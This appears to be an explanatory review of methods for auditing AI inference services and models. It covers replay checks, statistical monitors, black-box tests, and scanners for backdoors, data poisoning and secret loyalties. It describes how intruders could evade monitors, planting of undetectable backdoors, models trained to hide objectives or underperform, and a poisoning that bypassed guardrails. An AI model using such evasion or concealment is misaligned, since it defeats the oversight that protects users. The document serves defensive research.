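The numbers grow in proportion as alterations get rarer. If an intruder altered one answer in 10,000, about three million answers would go out before the company had a 95% chance of replaying an altered one. An intruder who altered a single answer to mislead one person would face a 1% chance of a replay, however much traffic the company handled. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to replay 95% of its answers.

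Some services may be able to afford to replay every answer. Prefill costs so much less than generation that replaying every short answer might add only 20–33% to the computing bill. A company could replay every answer in high-stakes uses, such as medical advice, and a small sample of the rest.

The checker can also replay an altered answer without recognising it. The "No" in the contract example would pass, because its margin of 0.03 is well within honest noise. If the checker recognises only a fraction d of the altered answers it replays, the 0.0001 in the formula becomes 0.0001 × d. With d at 10%, the company would need to replay 300,000 answers for the same 95% chance of catching one, and with d at zero, no number would be enough.

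### Why the selection must be secret

All of this arithmetic assumes that the intruder can't tell which answers the company will replay. If the company replayed every hundredth answer, an intruder could alter all the others, and the company would never replay an altered answer.

Partial knowledge of which answers are checked also helps the intruder. If a company sampled only from its chat website, for instance, an intruder who noticed this could work entirely through the interface for software developers.

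Rinberg and colleagues think that drawing the sample at random inside a trusted execution environment would almost certainly keep it secret, and they mention that blockchain researchers have studied harder versions of the problem. If the company selects answers only after the gateway has logged them, there is no selection for an intruder to discover while the inference server is generating an answer. Learning of the selection later can't help the intruder change the answer.

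The verifier also has to decide which results to combine. An intruder could confine the changes to one user's answers, the first word of many users' answers, or the output of one chip. Averaging over the whole service could hide any of these. Rinberg and colleagues say that no single way of grouping the evidence works against every attacker, and they leave the choice to the security team. The first word of many answers would be an obvious place to look for steering.

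### Letting the evidence build up

In a conventional test, the verifier must choose the sample size in advance, but the right size depends on how often the intruder acts, which the verifier does not know. The monitor in *Anytime-valid detection* updates its running totals after every replayed answer and can raise the alarm at any point, so it needs no fixed sample size.

Before each answer, the monitor uses the earlier answers to set how much the new one can change the total for each mismatch size. If mismatches of that size have been no more common than the assumed honest rate, q, the new answer leaves the total unchanged. The further their rate has exceeded q, the more the new answer can change the total.

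An obvious attack therefore triggers the alarm quickly, while the monitor can keep collecting evidence of a faint one. If q is 10% and an attack raises the true rate to 50%, the alarm takes about 14 replayed answers. If the attack raises it only to 15%, the alarm takes about 590. Both figures are best cases, because they assume the monitor reacts with the ideal strength from the start. They also assume only one of the seven totals grows, so that total must reach 1,400 by itself to raise the average to the alarm level of 200.

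In the paper's experiments, the alarm against an attacker without the seed took a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, because this attacker could make changes only where honest noise was likely. The researchers tested three leak rates on each model and counted how many of 1,000 simulated runs raised an alarm within 250 answers:

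| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

None of the honest runs raised an alarm. Honest runs of the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced more large mismatches, which made the attacker harder to detect. The researchers suspect that routing between experts caused the extra mismatches, but they caution that four models are too few to attribute them to the design.

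These attackers tampered with every answer in the run, and the monitor replayed every answer. The monitor typically needed 85 answers for Qwen3-32B at the middle leak rate, which would correspond to 8,500 answers served at a 1% replay rate.

An intruder who alters only a few answers could escape detection, because the monitor sets q cautiously high from 125 honest answers. If three of the 125 reach some level, the observed rate is 2.4%, but the monitor sets q at about 10%. An intruder who altered 1% of answers could raise the true rate to about 3.4% at most, which is still below q. The total would therefore not build up, however long the monitor ran.

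With a larger calibration set of 12,500 honest answers and the same observed rate, q would be about 2.9%, and evidence against this intruder could slowly accumulate. Raising the alarm would probably still take more than 10,000 replays, whereas about 300 are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer.

A test for steering could use the direction of the changes, which this monitor ignores. Ordinary rounding errors should turn "Yes" into "No" about as often as the reverse, while an intruder with a preference would push only one way. If 20 near-ties on the same question flipped, the chance that evenly balanced noise would send them all towards "No" is about one in a million. The verifier would have to choose the question before looking at the results, since among thousands of questions a few will look lopsided by chance. It would also need enough replays of that question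 to find 20 flips, so the test is more practical for a popular topic than for a single user's contract.

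## What can an auditor learn without the provider's weights or seed?

Most outsiders who want to check an AI service have no log, no seed and no access to the provider's machines. They can only send prompts and read the answers. If the model's weights are public, they can also run their own reference copy.

Without the seed, an auditor can learn little from a single answer. In the kettle example, an honest server writes "shelf" 9% of the time, so seeing it once is no reason to object. If "shelf" appeared in 40 answers out of 100, something would be wrong. The auditor therefore has to collect many answers and test whether they follow the reference model's distribution.

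### Comparing two samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) took 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. For each passage, they collected about 10 continuations of up to 50 tokens from the service and the same number from the reference model.

With so few samples, two continuations are rarely identical. The test therefore counts the positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token. This similarity score is the test's kernel. The test then computes a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

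MMD = average score within the reference sample + average score within the service's sample − 2 × average score between the samples

Suppose two continuations from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but a continuation from the service and one from the reference agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources were the same model, it would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the continuations, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance that large, the auditor flags the service.

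In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed weights and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. Power is the chance of flagging a service that really differs. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also loses power when a service returns plain text, because the auditor has to compare characters instead of tokens. With plain text, it caught nearly every substitution of one model for another but detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

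In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and flagged 11, at less than $1 per audit. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication. The results are too old to show what the same companies serve today.

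*AgentProv* (2026) uses the same distance to check a model's choice of tools. Two choices count as similar only if the same prompt template led to the same tool. Because there are few possible choices, enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the model makes each one.

### Ranking each answer against a hundred others

The kernel test sends each prompt about ten times, so a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and route those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead send 100 ordinary user prompts once each.

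For every prompt, the auditor also draws 100 answers from the reference model, then uses that model to score them and the service's answer. At each position, the model ranks its vocabulary from most to least likely, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score. The auditor then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores, breaking ties at random.

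If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should land in each tenth. If a cheaper model chose unlikely words too often, too many answers would land near the top. The auditor measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest position, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the positions are evenly spread, every term in the sum is close to zero.

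Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 queries each. They varied the share of traffic that the provider diverted to an altered model from none to all of it, and averaged the power over that range:

| Alteration | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit weights, Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit weights, Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit weights, same three models | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
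| Hidden jailbreaking prompt, six cases | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a score of 0.05 is no better than chance. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit weights in Gemma or Mistral.

On live services, the rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B from Nebius and Novita in more than 96% of trials. The kernel test flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service left out a space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the kernel test's flagging rate fell to 21%.

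The rank test needs the reference model's logits, so it works only for models with public weights. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows the method and diverts only the prompts least likely to give an unusual ranking.

An honest provider can also fail both tests. *CertClaim* (2026) argues that the tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so a legitimate change in how the provider runs the model looks like a substitution. Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a small Qwen3 model. On a prompt with many plausible answers, the 4-bit version could be detected from a single reply 42% of the time. On a more predictable prompt, the rate was 6%, against a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

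### Questions on the edge between two answers

An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing inputs whose outputs are unusually sensitive to changes in the model. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) did this for image classifiers. Its motivating case was a backdoored face-recognition model whose accuracy on ordinary test images had dropped by only 2.35%, so testing it on such images would have revealed very little.

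The method prepares a secret set of images, called markers, that should change class after even a small change to the weights. One algorithm creates images close to the boundary between two classes. Another slightly disturbs the model's weights and keeps the images whose labels change. The auditor records the original labels and later sends the markers to the deployed model to check whether any labels have changed. The arithmetic is the same as for random replays. For a 99% chance of detection, the auditor needs about 460 markers if each has a 1% chance of changing class after tampering, but only 7 if the chance is 50%.

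A classifier always gives the same image the same label, so a changed label proves that someone changed the model. A changed answer from a language model does not prove this, because rounding can alter the answer even when nobody has changed the model.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use this noise by looking for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie for the highest logit. At temperature zero, the service should always give the same first token, but on a border input it switches between the two. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and the service then keeps returning the same one.

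The sensitivity comes from the low temperature. If a change separates two tied logits by 0.01, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too little to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If one token already led by a wide margin, the same change would have no visible effect at the low temperature.

The auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times and records how often each token appears. Later checks need only five of these prompts, with three samples each. On models with up to 9 billion parameters, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The kernel test reached 0.61 at the same cost.

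Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model.

The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token. Batch-invariant kernels would probably also remove the switching at temperature zero, although a very low temperature might still reveal it. The auditor doesn't need the weights, but the method can only detect changes since the first measurement, so it would miss any steering already in place by then.

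### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

If the service's answers differ from the reference, the auditor still doesn't know why. Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that the cause cannot generally be identified from outputs alone.

Suppose a model's weights give it a 30% chance of recommending Brand A and a 70% chance of recommending Brand B. The provider wants these to be 60% and 40%. It can add a number to each brand's logit before the draw:

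log(Q / P)

Suppose a provider wants its service to recommend Brand A 60% of the time. It can do this by adding 0.69 to the model's logit for Brand A and subtracting 0.56 from the logit for Brand B. Another company could train a model to recommend Brand A 60% of the time without adjusting its logits. The two services would give identical distributions of answers, so an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of queries. This kind of adjustment works for any target distribution, as long as the target includes only tokens to which the model already gives some probability.

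The argument is sound, but only for an auditor who sees just the outputs. If the weights are public, the auditor can run them and find the 30%. The declared weights and settings then cannot explain the service's 60%, although the cause could still be a hidden instruction, a retrieved document, another version of the model or altered logits. With a closed model, the auditor has no independent value for P and cannot resolve any of the ambiguity.

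Camargo calls undisclosed commercial steering of this kind "Probability Placement". His paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and he does not claim that major providers do this.

### Measuring divergence topic by topic

As future work, Camargo proposes differential deployment auditing, which measures the gap between production and reference separately for each prompt x:

Δ(x) = D(P_production(· | x), P_reference(· | x))

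D can be any measure of distance between distributions, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the brand example, the total variation is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. The auditor then checks whether the gaps cluster around political subjects, companies, regions or types of account. Camargo suggests asking for each brand comparison with the names in both orders, to separate a preference for one brand from a preference for whichever comes first.

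The pattern could help with the problem that *CertClaim* raises. A wrong temperature or cruder weights should affect many topics, while paid steering should mainly affect the sponsor's products. The pattern would not fully separate the two, because ordinary faults also affect some tasks more than others. Gao and colleagues found more failures on coding and instruction prompts than on Wikipedia passages. An auditor would need control topics of similar difficulty, such as products with no likely sponsor.

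An auditor would need many queries to detect a small shift. By standard sample-size formulas, an auditor who knows the reference rate exactly needs about 20 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. The same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52.5% would take about 3,100 answers to that one question. That rise is the most an intruder could achieve under the tight replay threshold in the contract example. Testing many topics also produces more false alarms, so the auditor has to set a stricter limit for each topic.

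### What disclosure adds

Some providers return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its top few tokens. The auditor can then see part of the distribution directly instead of estimating it from repeated draws. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and average each candidate's log-probability over several requests. They compare the averages from two periods and use random reshuffling, as in the kernel test, to judge the difference.

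This check detected a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the kernel test. Changes made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, were harder to detect because they alter the model far less.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, and a provider could recognise the one-letter prompt and return a stored answer.

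An unexplained change can still be a reason to repeat a fuller audit. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that customers may not receive the model named in compliance documents. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that evidence from a fairness audit expires when the provider changes the model, and recommends a new audit whenever a service's fingerprint changes.

A disclosed checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) gives the auditor a reference that does not depend on the service's past behaviour. It makes the rank test possible and removes much of the ambiguity in Camargo's argument. It does not show whether the weights themselves favour someone, which audits for secret loyalties examine. If the provider also discloses the seed, settings and full prompt for each answer, the auditor can check each one with seed-based scoring.

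Camargo also proposes attestations that cover the weights, the serving code, the sampler and any rules that alter logits. These attestations would show that the declared system ran, but someone would still have to judge whether its rules were fair.

### Hidden prompts and filters

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. The system prompt can change too. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

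The rank test detected hidden jailbreaking prompts, but such prompts are meant to change a model's behaviour drastically. A single line about the length of answers, like the one in Claude Code's prompt, would probably be harder to detect. The benchmark behind the border-input and log-probability results altered only weights, so it doesn't show how well those methods detect a changed prompt.

Changes to filters are even harder to detect because filters act on only a few requests. A provider could replace its filter for medical questions, and test prompts such as a Wikipedia passage or the letter "x" would not reveal the change. An auditor could adapt the idea behind *TamperNN* by keeping a secret set of requests that the current filter only just allows. New refusals would suggest that the filter had become stricter. Detecting a looser filter would also require requests that the current one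 only just blocks.

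## Why does an exact copy miss behaviour trained into the model?

A replay can only find influence that enters after training. If the developer, or someone who tampered with the developer's data, trained the model to favour one party, the shadow copy favours that party too, so the two outputs match and the check passes.

### The shared-weights argument

A model's output depends on four things:

y = F(W, C, x, s)

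Here W is the weights, C is the code and settings, x is the full input and s is the seed. If the provider runs what it declared, the live system and the shadow copy both calculate F from the same four things, so the difference between them is

F(W, C, x, s) − F(W, C, x, s) = 0

This holds for every possible W, whatever its training was meant to achieve.

Benign noise changes the argument only slightly, because the verifier calibrates the alarm threshold on the same weights. If the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate, noise triggers an alarm on about 1% of checks, whether or not the model has a secret loyalty.

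Suppose a purchasing department asks a model to choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch, whose bids are equally good. A neutral model would give each name a logit of 2.0. This model's training raised Alder's logit to 3.1, so it recommends Alder 75% of the time. For one request, the seed adds noise of 0.2 to Alder and 0.9 to Birch. The totals are 3.3 and 2.9, so the model recommends Alder. With the same seed, a neutral model's logits would total 2.2 and 2.9, and it would recommend Birch.

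The shadow copy also calculates 3.3 for Alder and 2.9 for the alternative, so it picks Alder and finds a margin of zero. Replaying every answer, using identical chips or adding ten more copies would make no difference. If an intruder had instead added the 1.1 on the live server, the copy would have calculated 2.2 for Alder and found a margin of 0.7 for the delivered answer.

Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't detect behaviour trained into the model. Attestation can't either, because a hash identifies the weights but doesn't show what they do.

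Replay is still useful if an auditor has examined the weights W and found no favouritism. A passing replay is then evidence that the same W produced the answer a user received, so the auditor's finding applies to that answer. If the audit missed favouritism in W, the replay will miss it too.

### What the audit has to find

Trained-in behaviour varies in how often it appears. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish systematic bias; basic backdoors, which wait for a trigger phrase; and sophisticated secret loyalties, which advance someone's interests across many situations without a specific trigger. They consider systematic bias the least worrying because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

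If the model favoured the supplier Alder in every close comparison, choosing it 75% of the time instead of 50%, an auditor would have an 80% chance of noticing after about 30 answers. But if it favoured Alder only when the buyer was a hospital in one region, and such requests made up one in 100,000 test prompts, an auditor who sent 10,000 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including any such request.

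An attacker may not need much access to plant such behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

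### Questioning a model with a narrow loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether auditors could find a secret loyalty without looking at the weights. It used three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

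When a test conversation met both conditions, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1% where the plan would have helped a different politician.

The auditors had five fixed techniques. They could:

- ask the model directly about its loyalties
- write the first words of its answer and let it continue
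- write the first words of what looked like its private notes
- drop the chat format, so that the model simply continued a text
- let the model write the user's messages as well as its own

They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model to look for harmful behaviour. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Detection with the fixed techniques | Petri |
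|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Close to untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Close to untrained models |
| The above, plus the conditions that activate this one | 0% | Close to untrained models |
| The politician's name, but not the conditions | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Close to untrained models |
| Everything | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model | Behaviour appeared in 40–50% of conversations |

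In the first four rows, each percentage for a single technique and model comes from only 30 answers, so the true rate could be nearly 10% even where the result is 0%. But at the first three levels, the auditors collected 1,350 answers from the three models without a detection. Surprisingly, knowing the activation conditions did not help. The auditors at that level knew that an extremist user would set off the behaviour, but not whom the user's plan had to benefit.

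The bottom row is less encouraging than it looks. Petri's prompts were so extreme that the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An auditor needs a comparison to interpret such answers, so Lamerton and Roger repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The fixed techniques got a result 18% of the time for the real politician and 4–8% of the time for the others.

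Without a suspect, an auditor would have to run this comparison for every plausible person and condition. With 200 people, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that comes to 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger judge that such a search would take too much computation to be practical.

Confessions are not reliable evidence either, because models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions. In the fixed-technique audits, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but a manual check confirmed only 71 of them.

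These results probably understate somewhat how well questioning would work against a broader loyalty. The behaviour was less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the prepared tests, so auditors had fewer chances to see it. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable, which might also make it easier to trigger by accident.

### Reading the training data

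The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned, meaning they taught the loyalty. The behaviour still appeared in 55.5–64.5% of the relevant test conversations. Even when auditors knew the politician's name, none of the fixed techniques detected it more than 3.3% of the time.

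The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each set of training data. The model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, without any hint of what to look for.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
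| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | About 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | About 3 |

The paper reports these results as precision, the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, which fell from 71% to 60% and then 33%. Based on the expected numbers in the last column, the monitor found roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, so the monitor did much better than any of the interviews.

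However, the result at the lowest share depends on a single conversation. If the monitor finds one poisoned conversation per hundred on average, it would have a 37% chance of finding none in another random hundred. Reading 300 would cut that chance to 5%.

Rarer poison is much harder to find by sampling. A simple backdoor may need only 250 malicious documents. If those were scattered among 100 million, an auditor would have to read about 1.2 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The narrow loyalty needed far more examples than a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, so a data auditor has more to find.

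The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also obviously alarming because the assistant encouraged violence. A conversation in which the assistant recommends Alder over Birch would look harmless, so a monitor would have to detect a pattern across many such conversations. Lamerton and Roger cite other research suggesting that attackers can design training data to evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

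### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a wider range of behaviours. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users or invent citations, and others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Asking the models directly rarely reveals these behaviours.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. They ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

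| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a given start to an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected all the replies. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often had a useful tool but barely used it. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could make the model continue raw text, it never did.

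How the model had learned the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from examples and had been trained more strongly not to confess. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

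Access to the model's internal values helped only sometimes. On the easiest group, the tools that used it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One model in the easiest group was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 investigations by chatting, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal values down into more readable features. With two of the helper-model tools, which need no access to the weights, it found the bias in 15.

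The agent also misread good evidence. One hidden behaviour was a tone that grew more enthusiastic as the conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A stronger agent might make fewer such mistakes. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop gradually, so real cases could be harder to detect.

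Even the best rate in the table would be a weak basis for a certificate. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the audit never flags a clean model. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having one. If it finds 22%, as in the hardest group, the chance is 8%. Both chances could be higher, because the audit might also flag some clean models. The benchmark can't measure how often that happens, since all 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour.

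### Auditing games with human teams

In a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, human teams with different levels of access investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders could recover it, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

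Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a later game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Investigators could not identify these models with only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read answers but not see the weights.

These games suggest that skilled people can learn more from a model's internals than the AuditBench agent did. But four teams investigating one model can't establish a reliable success rate, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the game. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench partly for that reason.

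### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better auditors could improve on all these results, but cryptography limits what some audits can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their applications so that the model always approves them. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

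Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be undetectable. By this they mean that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, given certain standard assumptions in cryptography:

| What the tester can see | Which models | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained with Random Fourier Features | Certain lattice problems are hard even in the worst case |
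| All the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

One-way functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor in the top row uses a digital signature. The model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing existing signed inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones.

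The other two results cover testers who can read everything. They concern networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, so training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

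These results do not prove that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the results in the bottom two rows apply only to small networks with a fixed random layer. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature backdoor works with any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

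The signature result is still a good reason not to treat black-box tests as proof that a model is clean. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues brought cryptographic backdoors closer to language models by building one directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that testers can't make the backdoor's behaviour appear without the trigger, which is a weaker claim than saying the backdoor is undetectable.

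### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Most known language-model backdoors come from poisoned training data, and for these the theory is more favourable to the auditor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors where the model learns which inputs are triggers only from labelled examples. Call the set of examples S. Training on them produces a model, Train(S), and a simple test B shows whether the backdoor activates on an input x:

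h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Anyone with a similar set of examples can repeat the training and use h to predict which inputs are triggers. The predictions will be about as accurate as the backdoor. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the backdoored model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The backdoored models were 86–94% accurate on an easy rule that depended on one secret position in the list, and the defender's reconstruction was 85–93% accurate. Both were close to the 50% expected from guessing on a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

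The defender first needs examples of the trigger, and the proof does not show how to find them. Finding them was the difficult part of Lamerton and Roger's audits. Kaneko made some progress by using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then checking how the backdoored model responded. This worked well for simple triggers, but when the trigger required ten separate phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The proof also does not cover direct changes to the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

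### Scanning the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing what they are or what they do. Microsoft, which announced the scanner, describes three signs that it relies on:

- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Prompting a model with the special markers from its chat template can make it repeat some of them, including the trigger.
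- **A change in how the model reads the prompt.** When a trigger is present, the model's attention focuses on it almost regardless of the other words, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- **Tolerance for errors.** Part of a trigger, or a misspelt version, often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to guess the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored versions of models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company says the scanner works and rarely flags clean models, but its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

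The scanner works best when a trigger produces one fixed response. It would be less suited to the supplier example, where the model gives a different, sensible-sounding recommendation each time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if an attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a closed model can't use it.

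Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a method that does not rely on leaked data. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal values on ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never include a trigger. The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and looks for the ones where their internal values differ most. Prompts related to the trigger often stand out too, which gives the auditor a clue even if the exact trigger never comes up.

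On eight backdoored models, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for relevance to the backdoor, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random rankings scored about 0.01 to 0.02. This is a strong result for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. However, the researchers made sure the 518 groups included a few on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such subjects, but a real auditor could not check that theirs did. When the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

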